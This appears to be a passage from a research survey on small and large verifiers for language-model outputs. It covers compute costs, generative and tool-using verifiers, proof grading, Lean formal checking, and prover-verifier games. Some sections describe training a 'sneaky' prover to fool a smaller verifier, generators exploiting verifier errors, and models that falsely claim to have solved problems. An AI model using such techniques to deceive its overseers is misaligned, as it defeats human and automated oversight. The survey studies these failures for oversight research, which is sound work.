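Hossain and colleagues found that recent models' errors were strongly correlated. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on their test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three together equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The correlation barely changed when the researchers controlled for how difficult the questions were for the open models. Some of it may come from mislabelled questions, on which three good judges will all appear wrong. They tested for label errors with the open judges and found little effect,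 but those judges made about four times as many errors, so mislabelled questions would have accounted for a much smaller share of them.

The same study gives some reason to keep weaker verifiers in an ensemble. The errors of strong and weak judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open models, which averaged 66% accuracy, to six frontier judges doubled the independent evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8, and raised majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a majority vote of only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%, so with equal votes the weaker judges' extra errors outweighed the benefit of their independence. On a second test, about the safety of responses, the frontier judges were much less accurate and the mixed group did best, at 71.3%. A small verifier may therefore be most useful alongside a large one, particularly where the large one is often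 wrong.

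## Small verifiers that reason, compared at equal compute

A verifier with a tenth of the generator's parameters can use several times as much compute as the generator if it writes a long chain of reasoning about every candidate. Research since 2024 has shown that such reasoning can make small verifiers considerably more accurate. To decide whether the reasoning is worth the compute, a developer has to compare it with using the same compute to generate more candidates and take a majority vote.

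### What a verdict costs

A language model performs about 2 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for every token it processes. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, used this rule to compare methods at equal compute, although they counted only the tokens a model writes. If the verifier's reading counts too, checking a solution costs

(P_V / P_G) × (T_S + m·T_V) / T_S

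times as much as generating it. P_V and P_G are the parameter counts of the verifier and the generator, T_S is the length of the solution, T_V is the length of one written verdict, and m is the number of verdicts. The table applies this to a 1,000-token solution from a 70B generator, which takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs to write.

| Verifier | Tokens processed | Cost relative to generation |
|---|---|---|
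| 7B, only reads the solution | 1,000 | 10% |
| 7B, writes one 4,000-token verdict | 5,000 | 50% |
| 7B, writes eight such verdicts | 33,000 | 330% |
| 70B, only reads the solution | 1,000 | 100% |

With eight verdicts, the 7B verifier uses 3.3 times as much compute as a 70B scorer that only reads, or 4 times as much if the system has to process the solution again before each verdict. Verification compute varies even more in practice. Hidden-state verifiers add almost nothing to the compute used for generation, while the full Weaver ensemble used about 34 times as much compute to check solutions as to write them.

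The rule leaves out the compute for attention, which relates each token to all the earlier ones. This compute grows with the square of the text's length, so the rule underestimates the total for very long verdicts. It also excludes the compute used to train the models and run any outside tools. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, P should be the number used.

FLOPs are also a poor guide to waiting time, because a model can read a whole solution in parallel but has to write its own tokens one after another. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, a 1.5B scorer that only reads used 2.0% as much compute as the 32B generator used to write 32 solutions, but took about 0.1% as long (1.7 seconds versus 1,434 seconds on a single H100).

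Written verdicts tend to be long because the verifier often solves the problem again. Singhi and colleagues give an example in which a painter charges $1 per digit to number 40 houses, and a solution miscounts the digits and gets $61. To reject it, GPT-4o worked out the house numbers on each side of the street, counted how many had one, two and three digits, and reached the correct total of $84. Its verdicts were generally longer than the solutions.

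Verdicts can also be shorter than solutions. Zhou and colleagues report that the pairing in which GPT-4o matched its own accuracy by judging a weaker model's solutions also used fewer tokens. The saving depends on the number of candidates, because the verifier writes a verdict on each one. If a verdict is 40% as long as a solution, judging three candidates takes more tokens than solving the problem once.

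### Training a verifier to explain its verdicts

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenRM, a training method that much of the later work builds on. In its simplest form, the verifier reads a problem and a solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" It is trained to answer with the right word, and its score for a new solution is the probability it gives to "Yes". The version that reasons, GenRM-CoT, first writes a rationale that checks the solution step by step. At test time, it writes 32 rationales for each solution and averages the probabilities.

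For grade-school mathematics, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the candidate solutions and the rationales used to train the verifiers. It was given a reference solution when writing the rationales, which made errors easier to find, and the researchers kept only rationales that reached the right verdict. Also training the verifiers to write correct solutions improved their verdicts.

One of their examples contains a misreading much like candidate B's in the milk problem. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for taking both. The solution applies the discount to $10 instead of $20, so it puts the saving at $42 when it should be $34. An ordinary scorer trained on the same task gave this solution 0.999 out of 1, while GenRM-CoT gave it 0.0015.

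A 9B verifier raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% for a single answer to 93.4%. The same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised accuracy on MATH500 from 28% to 44.6% with 32 candidates and beat majority voting. In a set of multiple-choice tests, its advantage over the ordinary scorer grew with difficulty, from 0.5 points on elementary mathematics to 3.5 on abstract algebra.

GenRM-CoT was less certain about the harder problems. One MATH solution gave the line y = (3/2)x − 23/2, where the constant should have been −13. GenRM-CoT found the error, but its average score was 0.438, so many of its rationales must have favored accepting the solution. The ordinary scorer gave the same solution 0.827.

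The researchers trained verifiers from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B. On MATH, larger verifiers did better with every training method, and GenRM-CoT beat the ordinary scorer at all three sizes. The 9B model also comes from a newer generation, so its advantage may not be due to size alone. On GSM8K, all three verifiers trained to reason about solutions beat Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that was only prompted to judge them, with the same number of rationales.

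On MATH, GenRM-CoT needed 6.4 times fewer candidates than the ordinary scorer to reach the same accuracy, or about 5 instead of 32. But this comparison leaves out most of the compute, because at 32 rationales per candidate, GenRM-CoT had to generate 160 rationales to judge those five, while the scorer only had to read 32 solutions.

### Giving small verifiers tools

Small models make many arithmetic mistakes, and a verifier that makes them will misjudge solutions. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked a 1B Llama model to check sums of three-digit numbers. Its accuracy fell steadily as the sums grew from three numbers to ten, but it fell much less when the model could write and run a short program.

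T1 uses such programs as a filter. The verifier writes code to check a solution's calculations, an interpreter runs it, and the verifier accepts or rejects the solution based on the output. A generative verifier or process reward model then scores the remaining solutions, and the system adds up the scores for each distinct answer. The generator and the verifier start from the same small model, and the verifier learns both stages from larger models.

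Kang and colleagues also varied the size of the generative verifier while keeping the filter at 1B. With 64 candidates, the filter improved accuracy.

| Size of the generative verifier | Gain on GSM8K (points) | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | +2.7 | +5.2 |
| 3B | +2.0 | +4.2 |
| 8B | +1.5 | +4.0 |

On MATH500, the 1B verifier with the filter beat the 8B verifier without it. Even if the filter doubled the number of tokens, the 1B system would use about a quarter as much compute as the 8B one. But the paper's main experiments don't compare the methods at equal compute.

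The filter did best on medium-difficulty problems and in areas that depend on calculation, such as algebra and number theory. Accuracy fell slightly on geometry and on the hardest level of MATH. A filter that only checks calculations would also pass candidate B in the milk problem. T1 discards every solution that fails the filter, so the later scoring can't recover a correct solution rejected by mistake.

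The verifier in *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses tools as part of its reasoning. It examines each solution twice, once forward from the problem to check whether each step follows from the ones before, and once backward from the final answer to check whether it meets all the problem's conditions. In both passes, it makes a plan, checks the steps with Python where necessary and gives a verdict. The researchers trained it on 15,000 synthetic examples and then by reinforcement learning on 50,000 more, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

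The table gives accuracy in percent when each verifier chose among the same 128 candidates. Gaokao 2023 is a set of problems from the Chinese university entrance exam.

| Verifier | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentV-RL, from Qwen3-4B | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| AgentV-RL, from Llama 3 8B | 60.6 | 90.7 | 47.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, no verifier training | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
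| Process reward model, 7B | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Outcome reward model, 70B | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |

The 4B verifier beat a 70B reward model on all four benchmarks, by 24 points on MATH500. Before training, the ordinary Qwen3-4B reasoning model already beat the reward model by 17 points, and training and tools added another 6.6. The same method worked much less well with the older Llama 3 8B, so the choice of base model mattered more than having twice the parameters.

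Zhang, Fu and colleagues also report results for Qwen3 verifiers of three sizes. On MATH500, accuracy was 62.2% with 0.6B parameters, 68.0% with 1.7B and 79.0% with 4B. They describe these verifiers as untrained, but the 4B figures are identical to those of the fully trained verifier, so the increase from 1.7B to 4B may be partly due to training. Even the 0.6B verifier did better on MATH500 than the 70B reward model, though it was a point worse on Gaokao.

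The full verifier processed an average of 8,349 tokens per solution and took 323 seconds, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the base model. By the FLOP rule, a 4B model processing 8,349 tokens uses about half as much compute as a 70B reward model reading a 1,000-token solution. The 70B model would use less compute for solutions shorter than about 500 tokens.

The 7B process reward model is a stronger alternative to the 4B verifier, because it would use only about a fifth of the compute on a 1,000-token solution. It also did better on GSM8K, and on AIME it trailed by two problems out of 30. The main comparison doesn't include majority voting, so it is unclear how many of these verifiers improved on the vote.

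### Getting more from each verdict

Extracting more information from each verdict can also reduce the compute a verifier needs. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) did this without training. They asked a model to rate two attempts at a task on a 20-level scale. For each attempt, they averaged all 20 levels, weighted by the probability the model gave each, instead of taking the most likely rating.

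They tested this on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier. An ordinary judge gave both attempts the same rating in 26.7% of comparisons, whereas the weighted average produced no ties. A single weighted rating was about as accurate as the average of 16 ordinary ones.

In one task, agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared its output with the new query's. Another never checked its query against the real database and failed the task. Over 100 repetitions, the ordinary judge preferred the successful attempt 12 times and scored the two attempts equally 88 times. With ties settled by coin toss, it would have chosen correctly about 56 times. The weighted average chose correctly 77 times.

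Accuracy on the benchmark rose from 83.1% to 86.5% when Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%. The companies have not disclosed either model's size, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model from Google's cheaper line, so this is a fairly clear case of a weaker verifier improving a much stronger generator.

To achieve this improvement, the system rated each pair of attempts 24 times, eight times on each of three criteria. Kwok and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons by comparing each attempt with only a few early leaders. With 20 attempts and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190.

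The selection tests covered programming, robotics and medical records. In mathematics, the researchers used the scores only as a training reward, which cut the training needed to reach a given accuracy on MATH by about 10%. Programming tasks also lack a short final answer to vote on, so a verifier there only has to beat a single attempt.

### More candidates or more checking

Singhi and colleagues measured what reasoning verifiers achieve on a fixed budget. They used the same model as generator and verifier, fine-tuning it for verification in some of the tests. If the model writes S solutions and V verdicts on each, and a verdict is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

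S(1 + λV).

The compute for majority voting is S. For a fine-tuned 8B Llama model, λ was 2, so with 32 verdicts each candidate took 65 times as much compute as it would in voting. This verifier needed only a quarter as many candidates as voting to reach the same accuracy, but it still used about 16 times the compute (65/4). In tests that also included fewer verdicts per candidate, it first matched voting on MATH at 8 times the compute.

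The table gives their results for mathematics. The last two columns show the largest reported gain over voting and how much more compute that gain took than voting did at its best.

| Model and benchmark | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, MATH | 8× | 3.8 points | 128× |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned, MATH | 64× | 5.4 points | 512× |
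| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7 points | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5 points | 16× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double the accuracy | 256× |

The MATH tests used 128 problems, so 3.8 points is about five problems and 1.7 points about two. The ratios are rough, but for every model, voting over more solutions works better than verification on a small budget. With the 8B Llama model, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and after that only verification improved accuracy with more compute. Verification helped most on the hardest MATH problems, where the fine-tuned 8B verifier beat voting by up to a relative 30%.

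Even when a budget is large enough for verification, most of any increase should go into generating more solutions. For the 8B model, the best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power of 0.57, and the best number of verdicts per solution grew as the budget to the power of 0.39. With ten times the compute, the best allocation therefore has 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each. Better verifiers also change the balance. The fine-tuned 8B verifier reached the same accuracy as an untrained one with as little as one-sixteenth of the compute.

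Because the generator and verifier were always the same size, these results don't show what a smaller verifier could do. The formula gives a rough estimate of the compute it would need if the verdict term is multiplied by r, the ratio of verifier size to generator size, making the total S(1 + rλV). With an equal-sized verifier, 256 candidates with 32 verdicts each take 130 times as much compute as a vote over 128 solutions, close to the measured 128 times. A verifier a tenth of the size would reduce this to 15 times, and one a hundredth of the size to 3.3 times. A smaller verifier would have to judge as well as the larger one to give the same gain in accuracy.

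### Small scorers that only read

If written verdicts take so much compute, a developer might do better with a small scorer that writes nothing. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* argues for this approach with a 1.5B scorer, about 1/21 the size of the 32B generator. The researchers trained the scorer on solutions from ten models to rank correct solutions above wrong ones to the same problem. Both the scorer and the generator come from DeepSeek's R1 family of reasoning models. The scorer reads only the final write-up, not the long reasoning before it.

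The table gives accuracy in percent with 32 candidates per problem.

| Selection method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0 | 51.9 |
| Highest-scoring solution | 79.1 | 60.8 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 |
| Votes weighted by score | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 85.5 | 69.1 |

The scorer beat voting only in combination with the vote, where it added about 2 points for 2% more compute. The last method in the table gives each answer the average score of its n_a solutions, minus

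0.5 · ln N / (n_a + 1),

where N is the total number of candidates. Suppose 20 of 32 solutions share an answer and have an average score of 0.60, while a single solution with a different answer scores 0.95. The penalties are 0.08 and 0.87, so the common answer wins by 0.52 to 0.08. This protects the system from a single solution that the scorer badly overrates.

The researchers compared the scorer with Heimdall, a verifier that reasons at length and started from the same 32B model as the generator. Judging 32 solutions once each with Heimdall took a total of 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, more than the 2.0 × 10¹⁶ needed to write them and about 76 times as much as the small scorer used. Both verifiers used the rare-answer penalty, so they differed mainly in size and in whether they reasoned before judging.

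At 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per problem on AIME 2025, the small scorer was 6.1 points ahead. By the figures above, this budget allows about eight candidates with the small scorer, but only two with Heimdall at two verdicts per candidate. With only two candidates to choose from, Heimdall can improve the result very little, however accurate its verdicts are. It took the lead above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, where the budget allows roughly 34 candidates with the small scorer and nine with Heimdall. With one verdict per candidate, Heimdall never caught up within the 128 candidates tested.

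This comparison doesn't include a small verifier that reasons. If a 1.5B verifier wrote verdicts as long as Heimdall's, one verdict per candidate would add only about 7% to the compute used for generation. But it is unclear whether a model that small can reason well enough to catch a 32B reasoning model's mistakes. AgentV-RL's 4B verifier is encouraging, but a proper test would compare such a verifier with majority voting at equal compute.

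## Checking proofs and judging stronger models

Most best-of-n evidence comes from problems with known final answers and generators not trained to fool the verifier. Many tasks that need oversight meet neither condition. A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, and a generator rewarded for convincing a verifier may learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Researchers have compared fewer verifier sizes in these harder settings, but the results bear more directly on whether a small verifier can oversee a strong system.

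### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Suppose a problem asks for the largest whole number with some property. A solution might test the numbers from 1 to 50, find that 12 is the last one that works, and answer 12. If 12 is right, grading against an answer key marks the solution correct, even though the solution hasn't ruled out numbers above 50.

*Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), a study of language models' solutions to olympiad problems, found that the models used proof by example and trial and error more often when a problem had a final answer, and invented facts more often when it did not. It concludes that grading by final answer greatly overestimates the models' reasoning. This agrees with Yue and Qu's geometry results, where few of the correct answers examined had sound derivations.

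Most of the small verifiers in best-of-n studies were trained and tested on final answers. Such a verifier can do well by learning what usually accompanies a right answer, but that is little help in grading proofs.

A generator's claim that it has solved a problem is not a reliable substitute for a verifier. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and found that they almost always claimed success, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. One model often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Models have since become far better at writing proofs, but that alone doesn't make their claims of success trustworthy.

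### How well models of different sizes grade proofs

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, tested several verifiers on 204 proofs from three 2025 competitions. At most about one proof in six was correct. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-120b with three prompts, based on the majority of five verdicts on each proof.

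| Verifier | Prompt | Correct among accepted (%) | Correct proofs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | General | 18.3 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | Balanced | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Strict | 57.6 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained to grade proofs | Balanced | 54.0 | 94.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 41.8 | 95.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Balanced | 46.3 | 99.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 94.1 | 45.1 |

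Both models judged the same proofs, so these figures can be compared directly. An acceptance from gpt-oss-120b raised the odds that a proof was correct about 2.9 times as much as one from Qwen3-30B with the balanced prompt, and about 12 times as much with the strict prompt. But changing Qwen3-30B's prompt from general to strict multiplied the effect of its acceptances by six, and training it multiplied the effect by four under the balanced prompt. With that prompt, a developer would have gained more from training the smaller model than from switching to the larger one.

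Parameter count poorly explains the difference between the two models. GLM-4.5-Air, with about 106 billion parameters, did slightly worse than Qwen3-30B with the balanced prompt. Only 20.9% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

The training also seems to have taught Qwen3-30B less mathematics than its results suggest. Mahdavi and colleagues tested it on a second set of solutions, half with the right final answer and half with a wrong one. Of the solutions it accepted, 60.4% had the right answer before training and 62.6% afterwards, a difference within the noise. It accepted 67% of the right-answer solutions before training but only 17% afterwards. The researchers suspect that it had mostly learned to recognise poor presentation, such as missing justifications. gpt-oss-120b reached 86% on this set, although it had written some of the solutions itself.

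Another of their tests shows how easily a small verifier can appear to match a large one. On 292 human-graded proofs, an 8B model trained for the task was 83.8% accurate, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro at 85.4% and well above an 8B model without that training at 70.7%. But a tiny classifier reading the output of a 0.6B text encoder reached 75.3%, better than Claude Sonnet 4. A rule that used no mathematics reached 65.1%, beating GPT-4.1 at 61.4%. It rejected every proof if the problem contained the word "triangle", and otherwise accepted only proofs containing a row of three dashes.

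The rule worked because models often failed at geometry and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used dashes to separate sections. In best-of-n, all the candidates answer the same problem and come from the same generator, so neither clue would help. A verifier's accuracy on a mixed collection of proofs may therefore be a poor measure of its ability to choose among candidates.

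A newer comparison is more favourable to small verifiers. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested four open models and two frontier models on human-graded proofs of competition problems. The smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than the frontier models, but up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. The study attributes much of this gap to general-purpose prompts that don't bring out the smaller models' full ability. With prompts that did, Qwen3.5-35B performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

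Averaging several verdicts can correct much of this inconsistency but not systematic mistakes, which frontier models make too. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs that gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker model, had written for two hard USAMO problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither giving it a reference solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed this. If one proof in 50 were correct, and GPT-5 accepted it along with the same share of the wrong ones, about seven in eight accepted proofs would be wrong.

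Research mathematics is even harder to grade. *LemmaBench* (2026) had models prove lemmas from recent research, and expert mathematicians reviewed 44 of the proofs that a model acting as judge had accepted. The experts agreed that 67–83% were correct, depending on the model. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that frontier models solve nearly all university-level problems that follow a standard procedure, but struggle when a proof requires searching for a construction. The same verifier's approval is therefore weaker evidence for proofs that require such a search.

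Human grades also contain errors. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that the labels on the 292 proofs are about 90% accurate, which leaves little room to measure a grader better than 88%. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a stricter standard, in which several people grade each proof with a rubric and then reconcile their scores, but this is slow. Dekoninck and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their BrokenArXiv test by asking a model to prove a statement that a recent paper has refuted, so any claimed proof must be wrong. Such proofs could also be an easy way to test how many wrong proofs a small verifier accepts.

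### A proof verifier as large as its generator

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a trained proof verifier. The DeepSeek team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to those with fatal flaws. The team used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. The verifier's reward for predicting a score of s′ when the expert gave s was 1 − |s′ − s|.

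Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof the right score earns full marks even if the faults it lists are imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy at predicting scores stayed the same.

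The generator started from the trained verifier's weights, so the size ratio was 1. It had to write a proof and then assess it, and its reward was

0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

The second term combines the accuracy of the generator's own score with the meta-verifier's rating. A fatally flawed proof receives 0 if the generator scores it as perfect and 0.24 if the generator describes the flaws accurately. A complete proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so the generator gains more by fixing errors than by only reporting them.

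As the generator improved, the verifier needed new examples of subtle errors, and human grading became too slow. Shao and colleagues automated the grading by running many independent analyses of each proof. When an analysis reported a fault, the meta-verifier checked that analysis several times. The proof received the lowest score for which the meta-verifier confirmed enough analyses, or a 1 if no analysis found a genuine fault. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

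At test time, a single model both wrote and checked the proofs, using a very large compute budget. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. Expert graders confirmed that the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

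Repeated checks work well if each has some chance of finding the fault. A flawed proof that passes a single check 90% of the time would pass 64 independent checks about once in 850 attempts. If it passes a single check 99% of the time, it would pass all 64 more than half the time, and a fault that the verifier can't recognise will always get through. The search also strongly favours proofs that the verifier scores highly, which could lead to over-optimisation, although the expert grades suggest this did little harm here.

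DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a verifier needn't be larger than its generator, even for olympiad proofs, but Shao and colleagues don't report results for a smaller verifier. Their verifier also used a lot of compute, since it wrote dozens of analyses for every proof. A small model may be better suited to meta-verification, which means checking the faults a verifier reports. Shao and colleagues found that this is easier than finding faults, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples.

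Mahdavi and colleagues reduced the number of verdicts by holding a knockout tournament first. gpt-oss-120b wrote 256 proofs, compared them in pairs to choose 16 finalists, and then judged each finalist 32 times. The comparisons and verdicts take 752 model calls, whereas judging every proof 32 times would take 8,192. On one USAMO problem at the limit of the generator's ability, this method selected a correct proof half the time, while a knockout tournament alone never did.

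### Formal proofs

A verifier needs no learned parameters if the generator does the extra work of writing its proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a stronger generator can't get a wrong proof accepted by making it plausible, as it might with a language model. Best-of-n accuracy on formal proofs therefore equals pass@n, because one correct candidate is enough, however many wrong ones there are.

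The kernel itself can contain bugs. Lean's release notes (2026) report a July fix for one that could have let a malicious program pass off a false theorem as proved. A September release fixed three more soundness issues that AI-assisted testing had found. Independent versions of the kernel reduce this risk because Lean's developers can compare results across them, and any disagreement means at least one has a bug.

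Running the kernel can also take considerable computing resources. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes checking Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The code had 13 million lines, and the blogger's computer ran out of memory. Compiling it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, but did not require a more capable verifier.

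A larger gap in the guarantee concerns the statement. The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't confirm that the formal statement says what its author meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. This error is harmless because no proof of the statement would pass. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If someone mistyped the condition as n < 0, no natural number would satisfy it, so the theorem would be vacuously true and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

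In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an internal model produced the results, using the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on average. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. A complete formal proof would have exposed the error, since Lean's kernel checks every sign.

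Some papers with Lean code had no formal proof of their main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and estimates that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. An automated system that counted every paper with working code as verified would have made about 38 mistakes, even with a perfect kernel.

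Checking the statement can itself take a lot of work. In 2026, the company Axiom Math proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The post argues that the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system proved it. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, also warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

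Formal checking reduces the work of oversight, but a person or a trusted model still has to read the statement and its definitions. They do not have to read the proof, which may be thousands of times longer. It is an open question whether a small model can do this reading reliably. The task resembles the milk problem, where the hard part was working out what the question meant. Formal checking also helps only where someone can state precisely what counts as success, which excludes many of the tasks people want AI to do.

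### Training a generator to be checkable

Studies of off-the-shelf models don't change how the generator writes, and they find that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) instead trained the generator to write solutions that a much smaller verifier could check. They used models from the GPT-4 family and problems from GSM8K.

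They call the generator a prover and ask it to play two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the misleading or "sneaky" prover, it earns rewards for wrong ones that do. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. A new verifier learns to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
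2. The prover starts again from its original weights and learns both roles by reinforcement learning against that verifier.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role. A solution that scores 0.8 above average gets 0.8 if its correctness fits the role and −0.8 if it doesn't. Any solution at or below average gets −1. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell their solutions apart without checking the mathematics.

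The effect of verifier size was not what one would expect from most best-of-n experiments.

| Verifier's pretraining compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training; a weak prover with solutions that were hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover more accurate |
| Equal | The verifier did not become harder to fool; an accurate prover with solutions that were hard to follow |

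These ratios are for pretraining compute, so they overstate the difference in parameters if the larger model was also trained on more text. When developers increase training text in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute would then have about 1/32 of the parameters.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, which would explain why equal sizes worked badly. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that models miss more errors in their own solutions. But Kirchner's team tuned an important setting only for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, so the other sizes might work better if tuned too.

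Among the verifier sizes that worked, bigger verifiers were still harder to fool. The researchers attacked each verifier with new provers trained only to mislead it, or only to get a high score. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth round.

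Verifiers from later rounds also chose correct solutions more often in best-of-n selection. Kirchner and colleagues gave each verifier equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, drawn from up to 2,560 samples per problem, so that the prover's improving accuracy would not affect the comparison.

The team then tested whether solutions that a small verifier can check easily are also easy for people to check, giving human reviewers 45 seconds to judge each one. When they trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and the reviewers' accuracy fell. Solutions from the helpful prover stayed about as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

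The misleading prover's errors became subtler with each round. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single mistake in turning words into an equation, like candidate B in the milk problem. Human reviewers caught fewer of the errors as training went on, though Kirchner and colleagues say this part of the study had design flaws.

The experiment suggests that the verifier size a developer needs depends partly on how the generator writes, which is encouraging for oversight with small verifiers. One objection is that the verifiers learned from problems with known answers, which are missing in the cases where oversight matters most. Another is that GSM8K is easy enough for a small model to check most solutions. A research proof may contain steps that a small verifier can't check, however clearly the generator writes them. The tests also covered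 only a few kinds of attack, so they don't show whether the verifier would withstand a generator trained longer to fool it.

The researchers suggest avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a clear solution. Formal proofs already work somewhat like this, since a generator can find an argument in ordinary language and then translate it into Lean.

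### Verifiers trained on easier problems

One partial solution to the shortage of known answers is to train the verifier on problems that have them and use it on problems that don't. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) proposes this for tasks that people can no longer judge. It trains an evaluator on easy problems, with labels for either whole solutions or individual steps. The evaluator is then used on harder problems to rank candidate solutions or to train a generator by reinforcement learning. The approach depends on the ability to judge solutions transferring to harder problems better than the ability to produce them.

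Other best-of-n results give it some support, since GenRM-CoT and HSRM both transferred to harder problems after training only on grade-school ones. For proofs, the Qwen3-30B that Mahdavi and colleagues trained is a useful test because it learned from an easier collection than the one in the table. The share of its accepted proofs that were correct more than doubled, but its results on final answers suggest that the training mainly transferred a stricter standard of presentation.

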